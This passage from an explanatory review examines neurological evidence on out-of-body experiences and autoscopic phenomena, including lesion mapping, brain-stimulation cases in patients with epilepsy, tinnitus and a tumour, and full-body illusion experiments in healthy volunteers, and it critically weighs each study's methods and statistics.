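Heydrich and Blanke (2013), in *Distinct illusory own-body perceptions caused by damage to posterior insula*, compared nine patients with heautoscopy, seven with autoscopic hallucinations and 14 controls. The controls had hallucinations of other people or of faces, but normal self-location, viewpoint and self-identification. The researchers traced each patient's damaged or seizing tissue onto a standard brain, then compared each group with controls whose damage was in the same general part of the brain, eight for heautoscopy and six for autoscopic hallucinations. This improves on a plain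 overlap map because it can separate the brain areas linked to seeing a double from those linked to seeing people who are not there.

In five of the nine heautoscopy patients, the damage included the left posterior insula, and the difference from the controls was significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p < 0.01). In five of the seven patients with autoscopic hallucinations, the damage overlapped in the right occipital lobe. As Heydrich and Blanke had predicted, that group did not differ significantly from its controls. Occipital damage may therefore help explain why these patients hallucinated a person, but the comparison gives no reason to think it explains why they saw themselves.

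The insula result is based on few patients. In the study's list, everyone with damage to the left insula also had damage to the temporal lobe or the temporoparietal region, so no case shows the effect of insular damage alone. The controls, most of whom had damage in the same area, only partly make up for this. Two of the listed patients resemble Patients 2 and 5 of the Geneva series so closely that they are probably the same people. The 2004 paper had already marked the insula as part of Patient 5's lesion, along with the angular gyrus and part of the occipital lobe.

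#### Identifying with a double and being where it is

Only two of the study's nine heautoscopy patients reported being in two places, so the study departs from a single TPJ account less than its title suggests. In Blanke and Mohr's review, half of the ten heautoscopy patients reported this. Five of the study's nine patients reported a change in viewpoint. All nine identified with the double, but Heydrich and Blanke had used this as one of the criteria for classifying them.

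Two patients identified with a second body but did not feel that they were where it was. A 44-year-old man saw a familiar man on his right who spoke incomprehensibly, and he increasingly felt that this man was himself. He felt "duplicated" but always felt that he was in his own body and saw from there. A 15-year-old girl saw a white, transparent body leave her and float above. She recognised its face as hers and called it her soul, but she knew that she was lying in the hospital bed, and her self-location and viewpoint did not change.

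The posterior insula receives touch and other bodily signals, along with signals from the internal organs and from areas involved in emotion. Heydrich and Blanke suggest that damage there disturbs the distinction between one's own feelings and someone else's, so that patients attribute their own emotions to the double and identify with it. Five heautoscopy patients had strong emotions during the experience, while none of those with autoscopic hallucinations did, which supports this suggestion. Heydrich and Blanke argue that if vestibular signals also go wrong, the patient's viewpoint and self-location may change as well, which can lead to the feeling of being in two places.

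Heydrich and Blanke's explanation is an alternative to the TPJ for self-identification. For self-location, it keeps the older idea that vestibular and other bodily signals fail to combine, and adds the insula to the areas where this may happen. They call the explanation speculative, and the evidence for the vestibular part is weak. Vestibular sensations were more common in heautoscopy than in autoscopic hallucination, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09).

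#### One network or several

Lesion network mapping, unlike an overlap map, can link patients whose brain damage is in different places. Researchers take the damaged area in each patient and use scans of healthy people to find which other areas are normally active in step with it. They may then find that the damage affected the same network in each patient.

Blondiaux, Heydrich and Blanke (2021), in *Common and distinct brain networks of autoscopic phenomena*, applied this method to 26 patients. They concluded that the TPJ is the core region common to all three experiences and that each experience also involves its own networks (EPFL, *New publication on the brain networks of autoscopic phenomena*). Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Brain Network Signature of Autoscopic Phenomena in Humans*, used 25 published cases, six of them heautoscopy, and scans of 1,000 healthy people. Of the 25 damaged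 or stimulated spots, 20 were connected to the angular gyri on both sides. The network also included the insula, and the maps for the three experiences looked much alike.

These results make it more plausible that insular damage can cause heautoscopy by disturbing the TPJ. However, they are based on brain connections in healthy people, so they show which areas the damage might have affected, not which areas malfunctioned. Wang and colleagues' controls, who had facial palsy, amnesia, mania or Parkinson's disease, were also less informative than Heydrich and Blanke's. An area that distinguishes heautoscopy from facial palsy may be important for complex hallucinations in general, not just heautoscopy.

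### A second body that seems to be someone else's

Electrical stimulation of the left TPJ made one patient feel a second body that she did not take for her own. Shahar Arzy and colleagues, including Blanke, described the case in *Nature* in 2006. The patient, a young woman whom doctors were examining before epilepsy surgery, felt that somebody she could not see was close behind her. When she lay down, she felt the figure lying beneath her. When she sat and hugged her knees, it seemed to sit too and hold her in its arms. She thought it wanted to take away a card she had to read from during a test.

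The matching postures suggest that the current made her feel signals from her own body in the wrong place. But she experienced the figure as another person with its own wishes, and she still felt located in her own body. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership* therefore treats the experience as a weaker, felt form of autoscopic hallucination. Feeling a duplicate of one's body is evidently not enough to make a person feel located in a second place.

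A double's posture also doesn't determine whose body it seems to be. *Invisible doppelgänger and body image disorders in right superior parietal lobule stroke* describes a 57-year-old man whose companion also copied his every move, which angered him. It lay down parallel to him when he went to bed. He called it "my double" and another "me". His stroke had damaged the upper part of the right parietal lobe and the precuneus. He recognised the figure as himself, but the paper describes him as beside it, not in it.

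The feeling of a presence is also linked to areas beyond the TPJ. *Neurological and robot-controlled induction of an apparition* reports that lesions in patients with this feeling lie in temporoparietal, insular and especially frontoparietal cortex. The researchers also induced it in healthy volunteers, using a robot that created conflicts between their movements and what they felt.

### What "both places at once" could mean

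*The bilocated mind* (Furlanetto, Bertone and Becchio) divides the feeling of being in two places into three components: self-location in two places, self-identification with another body, and a second viewpoint. It argues that only heautoscopy has all three. The patients differed in which components they experienced. The 15-year-old girl identified with a second body but kept one self-location and one viewpoint. Patients 2, 4 and 5 had two viewpoints, and Patient 2 also had, by her own account, two self-locations.

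Furlanetto and colleagues describe the self in heautoscopy as being at the body and at the double "simultaneously or in rapid alternation", and they count either as bilocation. Their analysis therefore does not establish that anyone has two self-locations at the same moment, and such patients' reports can be read in three ways.

Patient 2's answer is the best evidence that patients can feel located in two places at once, because the doctors asked her about her position, not about what she saw. The teacher's interview is weaker support. For healthy people, Furlanetto and colleagues cite an experiment by Wissmath and colleagues in which volunteers watched a virtual rollercoaster ride and moved a slider to show how far they felt located in it. During another ride, they rated how far they felt located in the real room. The two ratings were almost mirror images, so if people felt 60 per cent present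 in the ride after a minute, they felt about 40 per cent present in the room at the same point.

Someone could give those ratings without feeling that they were in two places at once. They might have felt present in the ride for 60 per cent of the time and in the room for the rest, or they might have used the slider to show how absorbed they were.

**Fast alternation.** Patients 4 and 5 described their viewpoints as alternating, which supports this reading, although they said less about their self-location. Patient 2's experience might have been an alternation too fast for her to notice, or one that she later remembered as a single scene. However, she did not describe any switching, and her report contains no other direct evidence of it.

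Liang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Double body effect induced by integrating proprioceptive-vestibular and visual information*, tried to rule out the possibility that people in a related illusion were switching between bodies. Volunteers stood on a wobbling balance ball in virtual reality and saw two identical virtual bodies wobble exactly as they did. Many felt that both bodies were theirs. In a further test with 36 people, the researchers sent a virtual saw blade flying at one of the bodies, chosen at random, and measured sweating on the skin, a sign of alarm. If people had felt that only one body was theirs at a time, the blade should have threatened the other body about half the time and caused less alarm on average. Instead, it caused as much alarm as a threat to the virtual body did when only that body moved with them.

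This is suggestive, but alarm at the random threat was not quite significantly greater than alarm at a threat to a body that did not move with them (p = 0.051). The blade might also have drawn attention to the threatened body and made people feel, at that moment, that it was theirs.

**One self-location with a second viewpoint.** On this reading, Patient 2 felt located in her body and also had a vivid view of herself from the foot of the bed. This fits her statement that she did not feel out of her body. It also fits Heydrich and Blanke's finding that more of their patients reported a changed viewpoint than reported being in two places. Furlanetto and colleagues describe an experiment by Samson and colleagues that shows how easily people process a second viewpoint. Volunteers counted the discs visible in a picture of a room, and were slower and less accurate when a figure in the picture could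 see a different number, even when they had to ignore the figure's view. Furlanetto and colleagues count such perspective taking as a form of bilocated self-location, but the volunteers did not need to feel that they were standing where the figure stood.

Liang and colleagues' volunteers offer a closer parallel. They felt that their body was in both places, but in a test of self-location that used numbered balls spread out in front of them, most felt that they were at their single viewpoint, midway between the two bodies. Liang and colleagues conclude that people can feel that they are somewhere other than where they feel their body is. A patient who says "I am at both positions" may thus be reporting two bodies and not two self-locations. This reading is harder to apply to Patient 2, who felt as if she were *standing* at the foot of the bed, which sounds like more than having a view from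 there.

#### A test that could separate them

Interviews after the event cannot distinguish these readings well, because a patient who switched quickly between two places may remember the same thing as a patient who was in both at once. A test during the experience could distinguish them better. For example, a doctor could make a very short click near the bed, ask "How far away from you was that?", and allow the patient to give more than one answer.

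| Reading | Expected answers |
|---|---|
| Two simultaneous self-locations | Two distances for the same click |
| Fast alternation | One distance for each click, sometimes from the body and sometimes from the other position |
| One self-location with a second viewpoint | One distance each time, always from the same position, even while the patient describes two views |

The test would not be perfect, since a patient could switch positions while working out the answer. Patients must also be free to give two answers because, as Furlanetto and colleagues point out, people who have to indicate a single location may choose a compromise between two, which would make a double location look like one displaced location.

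The experience would also have to last long enough for several clicks, or recur often. The teacher would have been a good candidate, but she declined further examinations after the recording, and a new epilepsy drug then stopped her seizures.

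## A tinnitus patient and a tumour patient under stimulation

Patient 2's two views are hard to interpret because it was unclear where she felt she was. A man in Antwerp reported a simpler experience under electrical stimulation. He felt that his location had changed, but he still saw the room from the same viewpoint.

*Visualizing Out-of-Body Experience in the Brain* (De Ridder, Van Laere and colleagues, 2007) describes a 63-year-old man with severe tinnitus (a persistent ringing or noise) in one ear. Drugs and psychological treatment had not helped, so his doctors tried stimulating his auditory cortex. They played him a sound that matched the tinnitus, used a brain scan to find the area that responded, and checked that magnetic pulses aimed there quietened the noise for a while. They then laid a flat strip of electrodes over the area, outside the membrane that covers the brain. The strip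 lay over the TPJ, at the point where the right superior temporal gyrus meets the angular gyrus.

The current did not relieve his tinnitus, but under certain settings he felt that he was outside his body. According to NEJM Clinician, he reported this spontaneously, before the researchers decided to study it. The feeling began within a second of the current starting and lasted 15 to 21 seconds, with an average of 17. He always felt that he was about 50 cm behind his body and to the left, and he could not move from there at will. He stayed fully conscious, saw his surroundings from his real position and did not see his body from outside.

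### Self-location without a change of viewpoint

Self-location and viewpoint normally coincide, but the tinnitus patient still saw from behind his own eyes while no longer feeling that he was there. The brain must therefore have some way of arriving at self-location other than viewpoint, presumably through touch, posture and balance, and this can go wrong while the viewpoint stays normal. The Geneva woman's experience is compatible with viewpoint determining self-location, because she felt that she was near the ceiling and also saw the room from there.

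The tinnitus patient had an OBE by De Ridder and colleagues' broad definition, but not by the strict one that Blanke, Faivre and Dieguez (2016) keep in the second edition of *Leaving Body and Life Behind*. Later summaries can obscure this difference. For example, *The vestibular system*, a review article, cites him among patients whose self-identification, self-location and viewpoint all left the body, but his viewpoint never did, and the case report mentions no second body that he took for his own. Counting him as a full case makes the three components look more tightly linked than they are.

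The main weakness of the case is that De Ridder and colleagues do not quote the patient's own words. They report only that he felt he was behind his body, and do not say whether they asked if he also felt he was still in it. If he did, his experience would be closer to heautoscopy without a visible double. He might also have felt a second body behind him, as the young woman in the earlier stimulation study did, but taken it for himself rather than a stranger. In either case, his description would still show that felt location can differ from viewpoint, but it would no longer show that his self-location had simply moved.

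The effect was similar whether he was sitting or lying down. When he lay on his back in the scanner, a point half a metre behind him would have been in or below the table. De Ridder and colleagues do not discuss this. If he still meant "on the side of my back" by "behind", the displacement was fixed relative to his body and not to the room or to gravity.

That would fit the double-failure model poorly, because the model attributes OBEs to otolith signals, which change when a person lies down. The case report also mentions no floating, rising or falling, so it gives no positive evidence of a vestibular fault.

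### What the scans measured

Seventeen seconds is long for an induced OBE; the Geneva woman's lasted about two. De Ridder and colleagues could therefore scan the patient with a form of positron emission tomography (PET) that shows where a small dose of radioactive water in the bloodstream collects in the brain. More of it reaches areas with greater blood flow, where the nerve cells are usually more active.

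The researchers made 12 scans with three stimulation settings in random order. Only one setting induced out-of-body experiences. The patient pressed a button when an experience began and again when it ended, and described it after the scan.

| Setting | Voltage | Pulses per second | Scans | Felt outside his body? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong bursts | 3.7 V | 200, in 40 bursts of five | 6 | Yes |
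| Strong single pulses | 3.7 V | 40 | 3 | No |
| Weak bursts | 2.7 V | 200, in 40 bursts of five | 3 | No |

The two ineffective settings make it less likely that he was imagining what he expected to feel whenever the current was on. They also served as the comparison for the scans. With the strong bursts, activity was higher in two parts of the right TPJ: the junction of the angular and supramarginal gyri, and the posterior superior temporal cortex. Each area was about one cubic centimetre, and their peaks were about 15 mm apart. Both differences remained significant after the researchers corrected for comparing many points in the brain.

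Weaker increases appeared in the right precuneus and in an area running from the back of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to the upper cerebellum. These showed up only at a threshold without that correction, so they are more likely to be chance findings.

De Ridder and colleagues suggest that the two stronger activations have separate roles. On their account, activity where the angular and supramarginal gyri meet changed how the brain combined vestibular and body signals. The posterior superior temporal cortex, which they think contains an internal map of the self, then placed the patient in the wrong location. The scans do not test whether the roles are separate, because both areas became more active under the same setting.

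#### Current and experience changed together

The effects of the experience and the current cannot be separated in the scans. The strong bursts contained five times as many pulses per second as the single-pulse setting, and each pulse was stronger than in the weak bursts. The two main activations were beside the electrodes, where more current could have made the cells more active even if the patient had felt nothing. The precuneus and thalamus are further away, but De Ridder and colleagues note that they are connected to each other and that the precuneus is connected to the TPJ, so the current could have affected them indirectly.

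Timing adds to the problem. Each stimulation lasted 70 seconds, and each one-minute scan began 10 seconds after the current came on. The experience usually ended after about 17 seconds, so it overlapped with only the first seven or eight seconds of the scan. For the rest of the minute, the patient received the same current but no longer felt displaced. Those first seconds may have affected the result more than later ones, because this kind of scan depends most on the seconds after the radioactive water reaches the brain. But the paper does not give the time of injection, so it is difficult to know how much more.

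The long stimulation could also have solved the problem of the changing current. Researchers could have used the strong bursts every time and timed some scans to capture the first 15 seconds and others the last 30. The current would then have been identical in both sets of scans, and only the first set would have included the experience. The brain might still have responded less to the current over time.

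The patient's out-of-body experience ended while the current was still running. The cells under the electrodes may have stopped responding to it, or they may have kept sending false information that the rest of the brain learned within seconds to ignore. If the second explanation is right, self-location depends on more than what the TPJ is doing at a given moment.

#### More activity is not a failure

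According to the TPJ hypothesis, an OBE occurs when multisensory integration fails. The increased activity at the TPJ in the scans does not contradict this, because the current may have forced cells to fire in a pattern unrelated to the signals they were receiving. Blood flow would then rise even though the cells were no longer functioning normally.

But blood flow would also rise if the cells were more active than usual because they were reconciling conflicting signals, or if they were combining signals normally after the current had corrupted one of them. Blood flow is a rough measure of how active an area is, not of whether it is combining signals correctly. De Ridder and colleagues write of "disrupted" integration in their discussion, but they take this from the existing theory. Observing it would require testing how the patient combined his senses during those 17 seconds, for instance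 by touching him and asking him to point to where he felt the touch.

The PET results are therefore weaker evidence for the TPJ's role in self-location than their statistics suggest. The patient's reports are better evidence because they show that one pattern of current over the right TPJ repeatedly changed where he felt he was.

De Ridder and colleagues also acknowledge that the tinnitus patient's brain may not have been typical. Some researchers think that tinnitus and epilepsy both involve abnormal rhythms between the thalamus and the cortex. De Ridder and colleagues suggest that OBEs may occur spontaneously only in disordered brains, although doctors might be able to induce them in healthy ones. The idea that spontaneous OBEs occur only in disordered brains is hard to reconcile with surveys in which about one person in ten reports an OBE.

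### A woman awake during tumour surgery

Bos, Spoor and colleagues (2016), in *Out-of-Body Experience During Awake Craniotomy*, reported a more typical OBE, though from a less common brain site. Their patient was a 50-year-old woman with a slow-growing tumour in the left angular and supramarginal gyri. Surgeons often keep patients awake while removing a tumour from this region so that they can stimulate the surrounding tissue and avoid cutting areas needed for speech or movement.

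Nakul and Lopez (2017), in a commentary also titled *Out-of-Body Experience during Awake Craniotomy*, report that the woman first felt her right leg being drawn towards the opposite wall of the operating theatre when the surgeons stimulated the tissue beneath the cortex, next to the tumour. Further stimulation of the same area produced three OBEs. Each time she felt as if she were floating just below the ceiling, and she saw her own body on the operating table. She reported no OBEs before or after the operation.

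Like the Geneva woman, the tumour patient had a limb illusion and OBEs from the same small area, and she felt that she was near the ceiling and saw herself below. The repetition makes coincidence unlikely. Unlike the tinnitus patient, she apparently felt her self-location and viewpoint change together.

#### The left side

Nakul and Lopez found five published cases in which electrical stimulation of the brain had produced an OBE, and this was the only one on the left. It rules out the claim that only the right TPJ can be involved, unless the current took effect somewhere else. The right side may still be involved more often, but four out of five cases is poor evidence for that, since at least four would be on the right about one time in five if both sides were equally likely.

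Nakul and Lopez think a real difference between the sides would make sense, because the right hemisphere plays a larger part in processing self-motion and in taking another person's perspective. For self-motion, however, this applies to right-handed people and tends to be reversed in left-handed people. Nakul and Lopez do not give the patient's handedness. If she was left-handed, their explanation would predict a left-sided OBE. A slow-growing tumour can also shift functions to other parts of the brain, so her case is a poor guide to how functions are normally divided between the two sides.

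#### The white matter

The electrode stimulated white matter, the nerve fibres that connect different areas of the brain, whereas the TPJ hypothesis concerns cortex, where signals are thought to be combined. Current applied to white matter can affect the areas at either end of the fibres, so the surgeons knew where the disturbance entered the brain but not which area produced the experience.

Bos and colleagues used a scan that traces fibre bundles and found that the site was close to fibres running from the back of the thalamus to the occipital lobe, the brain's main visual area. Nakul and Lopez conclude that the current probably activated a network that includes the TPJ. They point out that the back of the thalamus helps people sense which way is up, and that its activity had also increased in the tinnitus patient. This agreement is weak, however, because that increase was one of the uncorrected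 results.

On another reading, the current interrupted signals on their way to the TPJ, leaving it with incomplete information about the body. The TPJ hypothesis would then remain intact. But the current may have acted mainly on fibres that pass beneath the TPJ, in which case the TPJ would simply be the area above the electrode. The scan does not show which reading is correct, because an electrode can be "close to" certain fibres without its current exciting them.

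The tumour patient felt outside her body only during stimulation and reported no OBEs afterwards, even though the surgeons were removing a tumour from two gyri of the left TPJ. The Geneva patients had permanent damage but had OBEs only during seizures. Her case, like theirs, suggests that losing some TPJ tissue is not enough to cause an OBE, although the surgeons may have left enough of it to keep her sense of location normal.

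#### Why are there so few cases?

Five cases is very few given how long surgeons have been stimulating the brain, and Nakul and Lopez ask why other patients who received current at the TPJ had no such experience. They answer that the brain's way of anchoring people to their bodies must be robust. They also suggest that these five patients may have been especially prone to OBEs. The Geneva woman's earlier impressions of flying would fit this, though nobody appears to have tested any of the five for such a tendency.

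The low success rate could also mean that the site is less important than it seems. Nakul and Lopez write that all five cases involved the TPJ, but we can't tell whether OBEs are more likely there without knowing how often surgeons stimulated it and other areas. The list also omits a case from outside the TPJ that Naduvil Valappil, Bulacio and colleagues (2010) had presented at a conference, in *'Out-of-body experience' during extra-operative cortical stimulation of right precuneus*.

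### Does stimulation further back add the seen body?

De Ridder and colleagues tried to explain why the Geneva woman saw her body but their patient did not see his. They suggest that disturbing the junction of the angular and supramarginal gyri shifts where a person feels they are, and that current applied further back also activates visual pathways, so the person also sees their body. They support this with their own patient, the Geneva woman and one of Penfield's patients.

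Penfield's patient is the least useful of the three, partly because writers don't always make clear which of his patients they mean. De Ridder and colleagues describe someone who had a floating feeling but did not see their body. This sounds like G.A., a woman who said during an epilepsy operation, "I feel queer, as though I were floating away." When Penfield moved the electrode to another point, she felt as if she were not there, and then "as though I were half and half here". *Understanding the Out-of-Body Experience from a Neuroscientific Perspective* (Aspell, 2009) instead cites Penfield's 1955 lecture, which describes V.F., the 33-year-old man who exclaimed that he was leaving his body.

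| Patient | Where the current was | Felt location | Saw from | Saw own body? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva woman | Right angular gyrus or its border with the temporal lobe | Near the ceiling | Above | Legs and lower trunk |
| Tinnitus patient | Right superior temporal gyrus, where it meets the angular gyrus | 50 cm behind and to the left | His body | No |
| Tumour patient | White matter beneath the left TPJ | Below the ceiling | Above | Yes |
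| G.A. | Right superior temporal gyrus, if she is the patient De Ridder and colleagues mean | "Floating away", "half and half here" | Unknown | Unknown |
| V.F. | Right temporal region | "Leaving my body" | Unknown | Unknown |

Neither of Penfield's patients is recorded as saying that they did *not* see their body. De Ridder and colleagues treat the lack of a report as a negative answer, but a frightened patient may not have described everything during an operation, and there is no sign that Penfield asked.

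V.F. would be a poor replacement for G.A. because the current also set off a seizure, and seizure activity elsewhere in the brain may have caused his experience.

Without Penfield, the suggestion depends on a comparison between two people, whose stimulation sites may not have differed much. De Ridder and colleagues say the Geneva electrode was on the side of the angular gyrus nearest the occipital lobe. *Stimulating illusory own-body perceptions* (Blanke 2002) names only the right angular gyrus, and the later Geneva work puts the site where that gyrus meets the superior temporal gyrus. De Ridder and colleagues describe the position of their own electrode strip in almost exactly the same way. The two patients also differed in electrode type and current pattern, and either difference could explain why only one of them saw her body.

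The tumour patient's case partly supports the suggestion. She saw the whole scene from above, and the current entered her brain near fibres that lead to the occipital lobe. Nakul and Lopez add that other research links the inner surface of that lobe to autoscopic hallucinations. Visual pathways may well therefore contribute to the sight of one's body, whether or not the electrode is further back on the surface.

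But De Ridder and colleagues define autoscopy as seeing one's body from an elevated and distant viewpoint, which combines seeing one's body with a change of viewpoint. People with autoscopic hallucinations see their own body without any change of viewpoint. Extra activity in visual areas might explain why a patient sees a body, but not why she sees it, and the table and the room, from the ceiling. Both women who saw their bodies also had this change of viewpoint, so we cannot tell from their cases which of the two the visual pathways produce.

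A better test would use one patient with a grid of electrodes. Doctors could apply the same current at points from the front of the TPJ to the back and ask the same questions at each point: where are you, where are you seeing from, and can you see your body? If De Ridder and colleagues are right, the patient's reported location should change at the front sites, but whether they report seeing their body should change only further back.

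## Tests in healthy volunteers and a larger patient group

The patients who had OBEs under stimulation all had epilepsy, tinnitus or a tumour. In *Multisensory Perception and Bodily Self-Consciousness*, Aspell, Lenggenhager and Blanke give this as a reason to study healthy people too, since clinical samples are small and many patients have been ill for years. Experimenters can also test the same healthy person under several conditions and compare the results. But nobody has made a volunteer feel as thoroughly displaced as the Geneva woman did, so these experiments look for much smaller changes.

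### Imagining the position of an OBE

Blanke, Mohr and colleagues (2005), in *Linking out-of-body experience and self processing to mental own-body imagery*, asked healthy volunteers to imagine themselves in the position and with the viewpoint that people usually report from OBEs. In tasks of this kind, participants typically see a drawing of a person with one hand marked and say whether it is the left or right hand. When the figure faces them, they can answer by imagining themselves turning round and taking its place.

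The researchers recorded electrical potentials from the scalp during the task. These recordings show the timing of brain activity to within a few milliseconds (ms), but researchers have to calculate its location, and more than one answer can fit the same recording. They calculated that the TPJ was selectively active between 330 and 400 ms after the stimulus appeared.

The team then used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil held against the head sends a brief magnetic pulse that disturbs the cortex beneath it. Pulses over the TPJ at that moment made volunteers worse at imagining their own body in another position. The pulses had no such effect when volunteers imagined moving an external object, so they were not simply distracting.

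A review, *Targeting temporal parietal junction for assessing and treating disembodiment phenomena*, reports the effect as F = 24.4 (p = 0.003) over the TPJ and F = 2.16 (p = 0.19) over a control site higher in the parietal lobe. It reports a sample of 11, but these p-values match a simple comparison in seven people, so 11 may be the size of the group in the scalp recordings. With seven people, the effect would be about 1.9 standard deviations over the TPJ and 0.6 over the control site. The TPJ effect is large, but its size is only a rough estimate because the group is so small, and there may also have been a weaker effect at the control site.

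Blanke and his co-authors also recorded from electrodes implanted in the head of a patient with epilepsy whose OBEs began at the TPJ. When she imagined her body and viewpoint as they were in her OBEs, part of her seizure focus became active. This links the imagery to tissue involved in real OBEs, which recordings from healthy people cannot do. But she is a single patient, and may well be Patient 2 of the Geneva series, in which case the result is a further test of a patient already in that series.

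#### Is this the process that fails?

If OBEs occurred because the brain failed to imagine another viewpoint, disrupting that ability should make people feel outside their bodies. The review describes the magnetic stimulation as an attempt to induce OBEs, but the only reported effect was that volunteers became worse at the task. An OBE looks more like involuntary imagery that the person mistakes for their real situation. A seizure or an electric current might set off the imagery, and the failure would then be in whatever normally lets people know that they are only imagining.

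This account explains where the view from the ceiling comes from, which a weighted average of body signals cannot do. It also fits the methods people use to induce OBEs, which, according to Blanke and Thut, often involve imagining changes in the shape, size, weight or position of one's own body. However, these methods also involve relaxation and sensory deprivation, which would weaken the signals that normally keep a person located in their body.

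The tinnitus patient is a problem for any account based only on an imagined view, because he felt that he was behind his body while still seeing through his own eyes. Perhaps imagery produces the view from outside the body in OBEs that include one, while felt location depends partly on something else.

A later experiment makes it less clear that the TPJ combines body signals during this imagery. Arzy, Thut and colleagues (2006), in *Neural basis of embodiment*, compared people imagining from a location inside the body with people imagining from outside it. Imagining from outside involved the TPJ, while imagining from inside involved the extrastriate body area, a region further back that responds to the sight of bodies. The volunteers' actual posture changed activity in the body area but not in the TPJ. If the TPJ had been combining the imagined position with signals about the body's real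 position, posture would probably have changed its activity too. However, the absence of an effect is weak evidence, and these people were imagining a location without feeling that they were there.

### Stroking in the scanner

To study felt location more directly, researchers use an illusion in which volunteers wear a headset that shows them their own back as if it were in front of them. An experimenter strokes their real back. If they see the strokes on the virtual body at the same moment, many feel the touch there and begin to feel that the body is theirs. According to Aspell and her co-authors, when the experimenters then moved the blindfolded volunteers away and asked them to walk back to where they had been standing, they stopped too close to the virtual body.

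In *Multisensory mechanisms in temporo-parietal cortex support self-location and first-person perspective*, Ionta, Heydrich and colleagues (2011) adapted this for a brain scanner. Twenty-two volunteers lay on their backs while a robot stroked them with a small ball on a rod. Through video goggles they saw either a person's back with a similar rod moving along it, or just the moving rod. The strokes they saw either matched the strokes they felt or did not.

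Volunteers cannot walk in a scanner, so they imagined dropping a ball they were holding and estimated how long it would take to land. A longer time should mean that they felt higher up. A real ball dropped from height h lands after time t, where h = ½gt² and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. The volunteers' estimates of about one second would put them roughly five metres up, whereas a ball dropped from one metre lands in 0.45 seconds. The times can therefore show whether someone felt higher in one condition than in another, but not how high they felt.

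The researchers also asked whether volunteers felt that they were looking up or down at the body. All were facing up, and all saw the same videos, but only 11 felt that they were mostly or always looking up. The other 11 felt that they were looking down at a body below them. The average results for the trials with a visible body were:

| Felt direction of view | Strokes | Estimated fall time | Left TPJ signal | Right TPJ signal |
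|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Matching | 1,071 ms | −0.14% | 0.11% |
| Up | Not matching | 991 ms | 0.73% | 1.14% |
| Down | Matching | 1,047 ms | 1.22% | 1.03% |
| Down | Not matching | 1,138 ms | 0.42% | 0.34% |

The signal is the change from a baseline in a measure of blood oxygen, which usually rises when a brain area becomes more active.

Matching strokes seem to have shifted where both groups felt they were, towards the virtual body. Participants who felt that the virtual body was above them gave longer times, as if they had risen, and those who felt that it was below them gave shorter times. When only the rod was visible, matching did not significantly change the times.

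The TPJ signal was lower when volunteers felt higher up, whichever way they felt they were looking. Matching strokes made one group feel higher and lowered their TPJ signal, but made the other group feel lower and raised it. If the TPJ responded only to whether sight and touch matched, the signal should have changed in the same direction in both groups.

#### How well the signal follows felt location

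The relationship between time and TPJ signal holds only within each group. The longest average time, 1,138 ms, came with a signal of 0.42% in the left TPJ, while a shorter average of 1,071 ms came with −0.14%, so the signal cannot be a simple measure of how high a person feels. One of the four differences in TPJ signal, on the right in the group looking down, was not significant (p = 0.09), and the researchers did not correct the four comparisons for multiple testing.

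Ionta and his co-authors write that they manipulated the felt direction of view, but they had no condition designed to make people feel they were looking up or down. They sorted volunteers by their reports after the scan, including some who had answered "not sure" and chose a direction only in a later interview. The two groups may therefore have differed in other ways that affected the TPJ. They suggest that people who felt they were looking down relied more on vision, and the others more on balance and touch. They recommend testing both directions of view in the same people, which would better separate these influences.

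Like the TPJ, both extrastriate body areas and the occipital cortex showed a combined effect of stroking, visible body and direction of view, but the 2011 paper concludes that their patterns did not follow self-location. An earlier conference abstract of the experiment, *Temporo-Parietal Junction encodes the Embodied Self* (2010), listed the right extrastriate body area, along with both TPJs, among the regions that reflected changes in self-location and viewpoint. The 2011 paper instead cautiously discusses that area in connection with self-identification. The claim that only the TPJ followed self-location therefore seems to depend partly on the analysis.

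Other experiments have also found effects outside the TPJ. *Changes in spatial self-consciousness elicit grid cell-like representation in the entorhinal cortex* (2024) links illusory shifts in self-location to the entorhinal cortex, a part of the temporal lobe whose grid cells help track where an individual is. *Distinct Roles of the Premotor and Occipitotemporal Cortices in the Full-Body Illusion* used light to measure brain activity through the skull and found lower activity in a region including the TPJ during the illusion. This decrease was related to how strongly people felt that the virtual body was theirs, whereas Ionta and his co-authors connect the TPJ with self-location.

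It is also hard to say what change in TPJ activity should accompany a change in self-location, because the effect has gone in opposite directions. In the tinnitus patient, blood flow at the right TPJ was higher with the stimulation that made him feel displaced. In the stroking experiment, the signal was lower when people felt higher up. These results need not contradict each other, since an electric current may force cells to fire in a way that an illusion does not.

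#### How it felt

In volunteers' written descriptions, the illusion was usually mild. One volunteer felt that he was looking down at his own body, but called the feeling of being apart from it "a bit weak but still there". Another had a stronger experience when the seen and felt strokes did not match, and wrote, "I felt I was physically located above the body I was watching."

Nine of the 11 volunteers who felt they were looking down (82 per cent) gave descriptions or estimates that included floating, lightness or elevation, compared with four of the 11 others (36 per cent). The difference is not quite significant by an ordinary test (p = 0.08), but it is what one would expect if the illusion shared something with OBEs, in which people also usually look down and often feel that they are floating.

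### Nine patients with OBEs

In the same paper, Ionta and his co-authors compared brain damage in nine patients who had had OBEs with damage in eight controls. The controls had hallucinated people or faces but had normal self-location, like those in Heydrich and Blanke's later study. The nine OBE patients included Geneva patients and cases published by other doctors. The comparison improved on the earlier overlap maps, which had no controls, but it was not an independent test because some of the same patients had inspired the TPJ hypothesis.

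Eight of the nine patients had damage on the right, most often at the TPJ. If both sides were equally likely, eight or more would have damage on the right only about one time in 50. This is stronger evidence for a greater role of the right hemisphere than the list of ten patients that Blanke and Arzy had published. However, Ionta and his co-authors point out that damage on the left may affect language, so patients with OBEs from left-sided damage may be less able to report them. The scans of healthy volunteers also showed effects in both TPJs.

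The damage overlapped most around the right angular gyrus, where it was shared by seven patients. A statistical comparison with the controls also pointed to the right TPJ (p < 0.01 after correction for testing many points). This comparison left out patients with damage on the left, so it included at most eight of the OBE patients and cannot show that the right side matters more than the left.

The result was also less precise than the label "the right angular gyrus" suggests. The region that distinguished the two groups lay mostly in three gyri, with 32 per cent in the back of the superior temporal gyrus, 27 per cent in the middle temporal gyrus below it and 26 per cent in the angular gyrus. The right TPJ area from the volunteers' scans was centred on the superior temporal gyrus. The two results agree about the general region but do not identify a single fold within it.

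Ionta and his co-authors take the comparison as causal evidence that the TPJ encodes self-location. But the comparison, like the earlier maps, cannot show how often damage to the right TPJ leads to an OBE. The researchers note that the right TPJ is the classic site of damage in spatial neglect, a disorder in which patients ignore one side of space. Asking a large group of neglect patients about OBEs would show whether such damage makes OBEs more likely, or whether something else, such as a seizure, is usually needed as well.

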